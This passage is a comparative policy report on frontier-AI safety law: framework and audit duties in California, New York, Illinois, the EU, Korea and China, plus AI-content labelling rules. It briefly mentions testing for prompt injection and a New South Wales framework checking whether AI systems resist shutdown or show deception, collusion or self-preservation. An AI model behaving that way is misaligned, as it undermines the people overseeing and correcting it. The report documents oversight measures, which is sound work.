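Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to manage the risks of the largest systems but does not require them to publish a safety framework. An operator whose system meets the act's three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry cannot fine a company for breaching this duty unless it first orders the company to correct the problem and the company ignores the order.

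China has no equivalent of the framework duty. Under its generative AI measures, a company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. The filing includes a self-assessment for officials and a short description for the public. These rules mainly address illegal content, discrimination and misuse of data, rather than weapons or loss of control.

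### Shared wording in California and New York

Governor Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Much of it matches SB 53 word for word, and elsewhere the two often differ by only a word or two:

| Passage | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "catastrophic risk" | "a foreseeable and material risk" | "a foreseeable and material risk" |
| Content of the framework | "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" | "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" |
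| Reason for the law | "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" | "Mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" |

New York's text also contains what looks like a copying mistake. California puts the duty to send summaries of internal-use risks in its transparency section, and a later clause that keeps those summaries confidential refers back to that section. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same clause with the same reference, but New York moved the duty to the reporting section, so the reference points to the wrong place. A court would probably read it as the legislature intended. The leftover reference is stronger evidence that one text came from the other than a shared topic or even a shared number would be.

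Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks and model reports required by the two states' laws identical, which is very nearly right. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thinks New York's change from "approaches" to "handles" may make no practical difference, though it could signal that the state expects more evidence of what a company actually does. New York's addition of "in detail" probably matters more, because it gives the state a basis for objecting to a vague framework.

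Apart from penalties, whistleblowers and the deadline for reporting incidents, the main differences are:

- **Registration.** A large developer can't operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names its major owners, renewing it at least every two years and paying a share of the regulator's costs. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.
- **Rule-making.** New York's new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can write rules under the act and consider further publication duties. California's agency has no comparable general power.
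- **Internal-use summaries.** A developer that wants a schedule other than every three months can set a reasonable one in California and inform the state. In New York the office has to agree.
- **Scope.** New York covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at its universities. California's act has neither limit.

The rule-making power could matter most in the long run, since New York's office could add duties that California's legislature never considered.

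### What signing the Code achieves

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list. The number of signatories overstates the reach of the safety chapter, which is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Code's lead drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers.

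The Code's legal effect comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Providers may rely on an approved code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the EU's request) is available. The Commission confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the Code was adequate for this purpose, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025).

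A harmonised standard would give companies more protection than the Code does. If a provider followed a harmonised standard that covers model testing, the law would presume that its testing complied, and the AI Office would have to show otherwise. A provider that followed the Code can offer that as evidence, but Article 55 creates no presumption in its favour. The Code's opening objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

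Signing the Code still has practical advantages. For signatories, the Commission will focus on checking whether they follow it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

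A signatory can withdraw at any time. It would lose the easier way of proving compliance, but its duties under Article 55 would stay the same.

### One subject, two designs

California, New York, the EU and Korea all regulate how developers of the largest models manage severe risks. China's rules overlap with theirs only in requiring an assessment before a service reaches the public.

The California and New York laws also use the same training-compute threshold, cover the same companies, require almost the same documents and set the same 30-day limit for publishing changes. The EU's rules apply from a tenth of that compute, have no revenue test, and require documents mainly for a regulator rather than the public.

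The size of the fines alone doesn't show how the rules compare in force. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattacks, but it doesn't mention publishing a safety framework. Only the Code contains that commitment, in qualified form. A company that stays outside the Code must therefore manage its risks or face a large fine, but has no express duty under Article 55 to show the public how it does so. Of these jurisdictions, only California currently requires by law that a safety framework be published, with New York and Illinois to follow.

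### Writing company practice into law

Critics often say these rules require leading developers to do what they were already doing. The state legislatures partly agree. Both acts include a finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, and both accept an ordinary system card as the model report if it contains the required information. The Code also has many precedents in company practice, which *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches to the Code's safety measures.

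Supporters can reply that a statute changes the consequences when a company breaks a promise. Before 2026, a developer that skipped a promised test mainly risked bad publicity. In California, a large developer now breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework or misleads the public about whether it does. It must also publish and justify any material change to the framework, such as dropping an important promise. These duties also apply to companies that would never have published a framework voluntarily.

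This reply is persuasive about broken promises but weaker about what companies promise, because each company still writes its own framework. Suppose one developer promises outside testers six weeks with every new model, and another promises "appropriate external input". If both allow two days, only the first has clearly broken its framework. The law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague, and a company can weaken a specific promise if it publicly explains why. The maximum penalty for a first violation is also less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

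New York can challenge weak frameworks to a limited extent, because it demands detail and can make rules. The Code goes further by calling for a "state-of-the-art" framework with measurable risk tiers, so the AI Office can object to a weak framework as well as to a breach of a strong one. As Gluck points out, neither state law prescribes particular tests, so even a careful developer is left unsure how much testing is enough.

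## Testing, evaluation and outside audit

An evaluation measures what a model does, for example whether it can find security holes in software or explain how to make a nerve agent. An audit checks a claim, such as a company's statement that it tested a model as it had promised in its safety framework. In accreditation, a public body decides whether a person or firm is competent and independent enough to carry out audits.

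A company can pass an audit with a dangerous model if the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own framework. For example, the framework might commit the company to testing for weapons-related abilities but allow it to release the model even if the result is alarming. The company could record such a result, release the model and still pass.

Tests also measure different things. In red-teaming, people attack a model to find its weaknesses. A human uplift test compares what people can do with and without the model's help, and a controllability test examines whether operators can stop or override a system. Penetration testing shows how hard it is to break into the computers that hold the model, so a good result is no evidence that the model's answers are safe. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU and the UK mention human uplift testing, in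 one provision each. Controllability testing appears in four provisions, three from the Australian state of New South Wales and one from India.

### One binding duty to test a model

Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Six are in binding law, and four of those require somebody to carry out a check. The paper lists two of the four as applying to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of Korea's AI Basic Act. The third covers the EU AI Office's own assessments of certain systems built on general-purpose models, and the fourth requires an audit of Brazilian courts' impact assessments for the AI they use.

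Of the 136 provisions, 90 allow self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party; a few allow either and are counted in both groups. Outside assessors usually begin their work when a product needs certification, after the developer has made the main design decisions. Slightly more provisions apply to deployers (43) than to providers (40), although a bank that buys access to a model can examine much less of it than the company that trained it.

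In the abstract of the same paper, however, Schwab and colleagues write that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. That conflicts with their count of two, and the Korean statute supports the abstract. Article 30 of the statute (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) is headed "Support for verification and certification", while the headings of Articles 31 and 32 both begin with "Obligation". Under Article 30, the ministry may support voluntary checks, and companies that provide high-impact AI must make an effort to obtain one in advance, a duty that is very hard to enforce.

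In Korea, Article 32 imposes a binding risk-management duty for the largest systems. A company could hardly meet that duty without testing its system, but the article does not specify a particular test. Korea therefore has a binding duty to assess risk, but of the twenty jurisdictions, only the EU has a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

### What the EU requires of providers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers can do these evaluations themselves. The AI Office can then run its own tests and order changes, so a bad result can have legal consequences even if the provider ignores it.

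The Act gives few details about the tests. Legislators left those details to the Code of Practice because generative AI was so new, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Code commits signatories to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the provider can't find qualified experts.

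Industry objected that even this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exception for similar models could matter more than the other, because many releases are updates of an earlier model and a provider can often argue that little has changed.

### State institutes that test by agreement

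The UK's AI Security Institute has some of the most advanced testing programmes of any government. It measures the dangerous abilities of frontier models, attacks their safeguards and runs human uplift studies. But the institute has no statutory mandate: it tests the models that companies choose to submit, and it can't make a company change or withhold a model because of what it finds.

A developer may share more with an evaluation body that can't fine it, but a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the eleven jurisdictions in the sample with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its own findings, the AI Office. The institutes in Britain, Canada, Germany, India, Australia, Singapore, Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France lack enforcement powers.

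Governments seem to have decided to build expertise first and impose duties later, if at all. Thirty of the 136 provisions assign evaluation to a national authority. Twenty-three, including some of those thirty, set up institutes, testing programmes or similar arrangements without requiring anyone to undergo a test. Canada, for example, promises in its 2026 strategy to expand its safety institute but creates no duty for developers.

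The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has agreements to test models before release with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House briefly considered going further after Anthropic gave a restricted group of users access in April 2026 to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of an executive order under which companies would release such models only "after they've been proven safe". According to CSIS, the order issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme.

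CAISI also has no statute of its own. In June a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If passed, the bill would make the centre harder for a later president to close, but it wouldn't by itself require developers to submit their models.

### Singapore's methods and the power of banks and buyers

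Singapore publishes detailed testing methods but does not require companies to use them. Its AI Verify framework names specific technical attacks that testers should try, which few government toolkits do, and a 2026 starter kit covers applications built on large language models. The framework, the kit and two other guides explain how to test for harmful answers and for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. The government has proposed a baseline set of required safety tests and, later, a scheme for accrediting testers, but it has firmly committed only to testing frontier models itself.

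Published testing methods are probably most useful to small companies that want to test their products but don't know how. They have little effect on a developer that has its own testing team and would rather not publish a poor result.

Other governments get more compliance by using authority they already have. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, which controls banks' licences, issued guidance in 2026 under which qualified outsiders must review the cybersecurity of a bank's AI suppliers every year. The review covers only ordinary supplier security, so it wouldn't reveal whether a supplier's model can help build a weapon.

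In the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, the data-protection commissioner accredits the bodies that certify AI systems, using a power that already existed for data protection. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would give a regulator a similar role over AI auditors, but neither has passed.

New South Wales relies on its power as a buyer. Under a 2026 assessment framework, which a government circular makes mandatory, state agencies must assess whether an AI system resists being shut down and whether it shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation. These questions are among the most searching in the sample, but the framework binds the agencies that use AI, not the companies that make it. An agency can refuse to buy a product if the supplier's answers are poor, but it can't stop the supplier from selling it to others.

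### China's security assessment and filing

China's generative AI measures come closest to requiring official clearance before release. In practice, companies whose services could shape public opinion complete the required security assessment and algorithm filing before opening the service to the public, and officials query the model themselves before accepting the filing. The process works much like a licence, although it is not called one in the measures.

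Companies prepare for China's security assessment of generative AI services with a document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), which sets numerical pass marks. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In separate samples, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a model that refuses everything can't pass.

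None of these pass marks covers weapons or loss of control, so a model could meet them all and still help a skilled user design a pathogen. China and the EU both require an assessment of powerful models, but a developer could meet one set of rules and learn almost nothing about whether it meets the other.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor once a year. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The act also regulates the auditor's access, the report, record-keeping and the publication of results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

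The law firm Akerman says the audit is meant to determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes a yearly audit of the developer's compliance. DLA Piper (2026) describes these as audits of AI models, which could mislead because an auditor can check compliance without testing a model.

California legislators added a requirement for outside review to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and the first version of New York's RAISE Act also contained one. As CSIS explains, both final laws only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. A Michigan bill contains a requirement like Illinois's, but it is far from passing.

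Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from transparency to verification. This is accurate when a developer breaks its own commitments, because an outside auditor with access to internal records is much more likely to notice than a member of the public reading a website. The audit does less about weak commitments, since an auditor can check little against a vague framework.

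The developer also chooses and pays its own auditor. Listed companies hire their financial auditors in the same way, but those auditors can lose their licences and have detailed accounting standards to apply. AI auditing has no standards nearly as settled.

### Licensed verifiers in the federal draft

The draft federal law that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 tried to fix both the weak promises and the lack of licensing for auditors. Under section 112, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations", and large frontier developers would have to hire one. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that these verifiers would check compliance with the law and judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. They would do this twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked, and would send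 the director their reports.

The narrower FRONTIER Act replaced this part of the draft in July. It keeps the licensed verifiers but requires only "very large" developers to hire them. According to PRIA, the bill sets the thresholds for "very large" at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes an ongoing assessment instead of the twice-yearly one.

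| | Illinois, SB 315 | Federal draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a verifier | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers |
| Who checks the verifier | Not a federal licensing body; the auditor must be independent | CAISI, through licences | An under secretary at the Commerce Department, through licences |
| Main question | Does the company comply with the act and its own framework? | Does it comply, and are its safeguards good enough? | Are its safeguards good enough? |
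| How often | Yearly | Every six months, and on request | Continuously |
| Status in December 2026 | Law; audits from 2028 | Replaced | Bill |

Illinois would require a developer with revenue of $700 million a year to hire an auditor. The FRONTIER Act would not, because the developer's revenue over three years would total only $2.1 billion. If courts decided that the bill's ban on new state auditing duties also covered the Illinois audits, neither law would require an outside audit of this developer.

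A verifier would have to show technical competence and independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and the government could revoke the licence for a material misrepresentation or a loss of independence. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the goals, and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to reach them. Policy Gradients expects developers to avoid verifiers known for slow or incompetent work.

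Developers might avoid strict private verifiers. Sellers of bonds paid the credit-rating agencies that gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The threat of losing a licence would discourage verifiers from being lenient only if officials knew enough about the models to recognise a lenient verdict, so private verification would still depend on a capable US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

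The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) concluded that the June draft was more demanding than the EU AI Act, because it required third-party assessment where the EU accepts a manufacturer's own declaration. This holds for many high-risk products but is less convincing for the largest models, where the EU doesn't rely on a declaration. The AI Office can test those models itself, and signatories to the Code accept outside evaluators, with exceptions.

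The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a September committee vote and, after the Hugging Face breach, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the plan for outside reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

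But on 16 September Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit to a date for a vote on the proposal and said it might not come until 2027 (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). Committee approval would not have guaranteed a vote on the House floor, since eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in early December.

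### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have given outsiders more access than any of these laws requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), from OpenAI, covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed area of work and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

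An evaluator working inside the company can see failed experiments and internal arguments that would never appear in a yearly audit file. They could also examine models the company uses internally but never releases, if the agreement covers them.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but not the same authority. A bank examiner works for the government, can order the bank to change its practices and stays whether or not the bank likes the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and wrote the terms with them, and no law requires either company to renew the agreements. The arrangements still give legislators evidence that close outside scrutiny is practical, which makes it harder to argue that requiring it by law would be unworkable.

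### What counts as failing

Suppose a human uplift test finds that 20% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure without a model's help and 30% can with it. Few of the rules determine whether the model has failed. Under the EU Code, the provider compares the result with risk tiers it wrote itself, and the AI Office can challenge the provider's judgement. An Illinois auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework. The British institute could warn the company and publish the result, but the company would decide what to do next. China's pass marks don't cover this risk.

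Safety testing is the most common mechanism in Schwab and colleagues' sample, with 21 provisions, but most of the rules that name a test do not specify the benchmark, the threshold or the result that would count as a failure.

Legislators have good reasons not to set a pass mark. Evaluation science is young, and a figure chosen in 2024 could be meaningless two years later. Results also depend on the tester's methods. The same model can look harmless in a short conversation and dangerous when it has search tools and several hours to work. A fixed pass mark would reward developers for choosing the mildest version of the test, or for training a model to do well on it without making the model safer in general use.

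The objection is that if the law doesn't define an acceptable result, the developer usually does. It may decide after seeing the result, when a delay would cost it money and a competitor may be about to release a similar model. Two companies could also get the same result and reach opposite decisions, leaving officials with no agreed basis for stopping either.

The World Internet Conference report argues for setting capability thresholds in advance and testing before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. This seems right for the most serious risks, because a threshold is most useful if nobody can move it after a bad test result. For common and reversible harms, such as a chatbot's factual mistakes, monitoring after release may work better than a single pass mark.

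A government can also set the acceptable level of risk and let experts choose the tests, which is how supporters describe the FRONTIER Act. Fathom, which developed the model of licensed verifiers, compares verification to a car crash test in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. CAISI, not the company, would decide what risk was acceptable after working with security agencies and outside experts. Car regulators can use decades of accident records to choose a crash-test speed, but CAISI would have almost no comparable data on AI catastrophes. Its first thresholds would therefore rest largely on expert judgement.

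## Labels on AI-generated content

Laws on AI transparency often combine three separate duties. A company may have to:

- tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, for example when they write to a customer-service chatbot;
- put a label that people can see or hear on content that AI has generated or altered;
- put a machine-readable mark in the file, which people normally don't notice but software can detect.

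A company can meet one of these duties and fail the others. A chatbot that is disclosed as AI may still produce a fake photograph without a label. A fake photograph with a working hidden mark still looks real to anyone who doesn't run it through a detector. DLA Piper (2026) also distinguishes marking, which makes the artificial origin detectable, from labelling, which tells the viewer about it.

The mark can be metadata (descriptive information stored with the file) or a watermark (a faint pattern in the pixels or sound). Metadata is easy to add and can hold details such as the name of the tool, but a screenshot doesn't copy it. A watermark can survive a screenshot, but holds less information and needs a matching detector.

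### Five binding regimes

China has the oldest detailed rules. Its deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, require services to attach a technical mark to what their users generate, and a conspicuous label where the content could mislead the public. Since 1 September 2025, the central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) and a mandatory national standard have specified how to apply them. The label can be a small "AI" in the corner of a text or, on a recording, the letters A and I in Morse code, according to an article by Yu Yonghe, a bureau head at the internet regulator, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026).

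In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output (Lewis Silkin, 2026). That grace period, which has just ended, did not cover the duties to label deepfakes and identify chatbots.

Korea's duties took effect with its AI Basic Act in January 2026. India's amended rules for online intermediaries, the services that carry or host other people's content, took effect on 20 February. India's IT ministry had notified the final rules on 10 February, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026), although Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, still described parts of the amendment as proposals that August. California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, dates from 2024. A 2025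 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start from January to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from January 2027.

| | Who must act | Media | Main exceptions | Removing marks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generation services, platforms, app stores and users | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | None for art; users can request a file without a visible label | Nobody may do so maliciously, or supply tools for it | Set by other Chinese laws |
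| EU | Providers mark; professional deployers label; platforms have no duty | Marks: text, images, audio, video. Labels: deepfakes and some public-interest text | Lighter labels for evident art or satire; none for text under editorial control | No ban in Article 50; signatories to a voluntary code promise to keep marks | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Korea | Companies that develop AI or offer products using it | All generative output, with clearer notice for realistic images, audio and video | Lighter labels for art; no notice if AI use is obvious or purely internal | No ban in the act | Up to 30 million won, mostly for failing to give advance notice |
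| India | Intermediaries, with more duties for large social networks | Images, audio, video | Routine good-faith editing; some educational and accessibility uses | Generation services may not enable it | Loss of immunity for users' content |
| California | Providers with over 1 million monthly users; large platforms from 2027 | Images, audio, video | Games, films and streaming without user-generated content | From 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip marks | $5,000 per violation per day |

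Small companies in the EU face the lower of the two maximum fines, so a start-up with turnover of €2 million risks a fine of up to €60,000. In India, the penalty is the loss of immunity, which exposes a service to lawsuits and prosecution over what its users post. This can't affect a company that had no immunity to begin with, and it isn't clear which AI companies have it. The government told Parliament in July 2026 that a chatbot's status depends on what the service does, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

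The rules on chatbots vary more than the table shows. The EU requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Korea requires advance notice for generative and high-impact AI. China's labelling rules cover services that imitate human conversation. California has separate laws on deceptive bots and companion chatbots. India's amendment does not require chatbots to be disclosed as AI.

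The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also call for AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for. An agent that phones a restaurant would have to identify itself as AI and name the customer it is calling for. Article 50 mentions only the first disclosure, and the guidelines aren't binding, so a provider could contest the second.

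### What needs no label

Under the AI Act, a deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" broadly, to include things that could plausibly exist. A depiction of an invented politician giving a speech can therefore be a deepfake, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't.

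Under the guidelines, the test is whether the content could mislead its foreseeable audience, regardless of intent. That audience includes children and old people if they are likely to see it. A product photograph that AI has made more appealing than the real product is a deepfake on this reading, though one with only a new background usually isn't. The test is broad, and advertisers will probably find it the hardest part of Article 50 to apply.

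Films and satire are only partly exempt. A studio that recreates a dead actor must disclose it, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as a notice at the start. The normal labelling rule applies to works that both inform and entertain.

India's definition is narrower in that it covers only sound and images that depict a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to find indistinguishable from reality. Fox Mandal (2026) reads this as excluding text by implication. China includes text. The EU requires marks in most generated text, but it requires a visible label only when someone publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest, without human review and editorial responsibility.

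Governments have also disagreed about the size of labels. A Chinese draft guide of August 2023 called for a notice that covered at least 0.3% of the screen or used text at least 20 pixels high, according to Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023). India's draft of October 2025 would have required the label to cover 10% of the visual area, but its final rules require only that the label be prominent.

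### One video, from the tool to the social network

Suppose an advertising agency uses a popular video generator to make a realistic clip of a famous footballer praising a soft drink. The footballer has agreed, so the only legal question is labelling. The agency downloads the clip and posts it on a large social network.

In China, the EU and California, companies that provide AI generators must put a machine-readable mark in the files they generate. India requires one where technically feasible. Korea accepts such a mark for ordinary output if the service also tells the user that AI made it, but realistic clips must carry a notice that users can clearly recognise.

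Rules on visible labels vary much more by jurisdiction. In China, the downloaded file must carry a visible label unless the agency asks for a copy without one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, in which case the generation service must keep a log for at least six months. In India, the service must label the clip prominently. In California, the service must offer the agency a visible label, but the agency can decline it. The EU requires the agency, rather than the service, to add the visible label.

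In the EU, the agency must label the clip so that viewers know it is AI-generated by the time they first see it. The hidden mark doesn't meet this duty. The drinks company has no duty if it only commissioned the advertisement and left decisions about AI to the agency. In China the agency must declare the clip as AI-generated when posting it, and in India a large social network must ask for such a declaration. Under Korea's act, an agency that only uses the tool counts as a user and has no labelling duty. California's act doesn't bind the agency either.

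Chinese platforms have the most detailed duties. If a platform finds an AI mark in a clip's metadata, it must tell viewers that the clip is AI-generated. If the mark is missing but the user has declared the clip as AI-generated, the notice says that it may be AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration, but the platform detects signs of generation, the notice says that the clip is suspected to be AI-generated. Yu writes that platforms don't have to run detection systems, which leaves a large gap for users who strip the metadata and don't declare the content.

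India also requires large networks to check users' declarations and display a label. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to let viewers inspect information about a clip's origin. The EU's AI Act requires nothing of a network that only distributes the clip, although the Commission encourages networks to keep marks and labels. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, can require the largest platforms to reduce risks from deepfakes.

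In China, a football fan who makes the same clip for fun has the same duty to declare it as the agency. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't require anyone to give viewers a visible label on the fan's clip, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's examples of such use include deepfakes that people post on social media. The generator must still mark the file. Since many misleading clips come from private accounts, this exemption is probably the biggest gap in the EU's labelling rules.

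### The broadest binding agreement

In *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (University of Turku, 2026), the legal scholar Xiaotong Sun calls content labelling a particularly notable point of convergence between the EU, China and American states. Comparing labelling with other subjects supports her view. All five jurisdictions covered here have binding rules on labelling or marking synthetic media, and the main duties are in force. By contrast, only California currently requires developers to publish safety frameworks, and only the EU has a binding duty to evaluate the largest models.

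China, India, the EU and California normally expect the generation service to put a machine-readable mark in synthetic images, audio and video, and Korea accepts such a mark for most output. The five differ on who must inform the viewer. China and India rely heavily on platforms, the EU on professional users, Korea on AI companies, and California on viewers who choose to check.

The purposes also differ. The Commission wants individuals to make informed decisions about what they see, while Yu's aims include showing who generated a piece of content and where. Chinese marks must contain the service's name or code and a reference number for the content. The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) also require services to verify users' real identities. Together, these requirements could help officials trace a clip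 to a person. Article 50 has no equivalent requirements, and under the EU guidelines providers needn't record the content's full history.

Japan and the UK have no general labelling law. Schwab and colleagues' map of twenty jurisdictions doesn't show how common such laws are, because labelling wasn't one of its four subjects.

### Who moved first

| Date | Text | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | California's bot law | Disclosure of bots used to deceive buyers or voters |
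| November 2019 | China's rules on online audio and video | Conspicuous labels on unreal recordings made with deep learning |
| April 2021 | European Commission's AI Act proposal | Notice for chatbots and disclosure of deepfakes |
| November 2022 | China's deep synthesis provisions | A technical mark in generated content, and a ban on removing it |
| December 2023 | Political agreement on the EU AI Act | Machine-readable marks as a duty on providers |
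| September 2024 | California's AI Transparency Act | Hidden marks and a free detection tool |
| December 2024 | Korea's AI Basic Act | Notice and labels, with a lighter rule for art |
| October 2025 | India's draft amendment | Labels and identifiers as a condition of immunity |

California was the first to require disclosure of bots, and China was the first to require labels on synthetic recordings. China also required technical marks a year before EU negotiators agreed to do so, and had published a draft of its deep synthesis rules in January 2022. China therefore cannot have taken its marking duty from the EU's.

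The texts contain little explicit borrowing from other countries' rules. The Chinese measures list only Chinese laws as their basis. Yu describes labelling as a "shared consensus among many countries" but names none of their laws.

Less direct evidence connects Korea and California to the EU. The AI Act lets artists disclose a deepfake in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". Korea's act, passed about six months after the EU adopted its own, has an almost identical exception, allowing a notice that doesn't impede the exhibition or enjoyment of artistic works. Drafters working independently would be unlikely to choose such similar wording, even if they all wanted to protect art. California's laws usually start on 1 January, but in AB 853 the legislature chose 2 August 2026, the day the EU's Article 50 began to apply. That suggests it coordinated its timetable with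 the EU's, though not that it copied the duties.

India's combination of user declarations, platform checks and labels resembles China's much more than the EU's. India published its draft rules seven weeks after China's took effect, so it could have copied them. But India already regulated social networks through its intermediary rules, and officials could have arrived at the same combination independently when they extended those rules to deepfakes.

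Countries may well have come up with the general idea of labelling independently, because each had its own deepfakes to deal with. In India, a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused an outcry in November 2023. In China, videos with a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the founder of Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. Those videos spread in October 2024, a month after China published its draft labelling measures, so they may have added urgency but could not have prompted the draft.

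### Do companies comply?

Chinese companies began labelling on a large scale once the rules took effect. Caixin Global (2025) listed DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and the video platform Douyin among those that had added labels, watermarks or detection tools by early September 2025. Yu reported that in four months the main generation services had labelled more than 150 billion items, and the main platforms had added notices to more than 220 million.

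These large numbers don't give a compliance rate, because Yu didn't say how much AI content went unlabelled. The two totals can't be compared either, since most chatbot answers never reach a social network. In an official survey a month after the start, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels and 60% found them useful. The body that ran the survey belongs to the committee that writes the labelling guides, and Yu gives no sample size. The survey also doesn't show whether people could identify unlabelled fakes.

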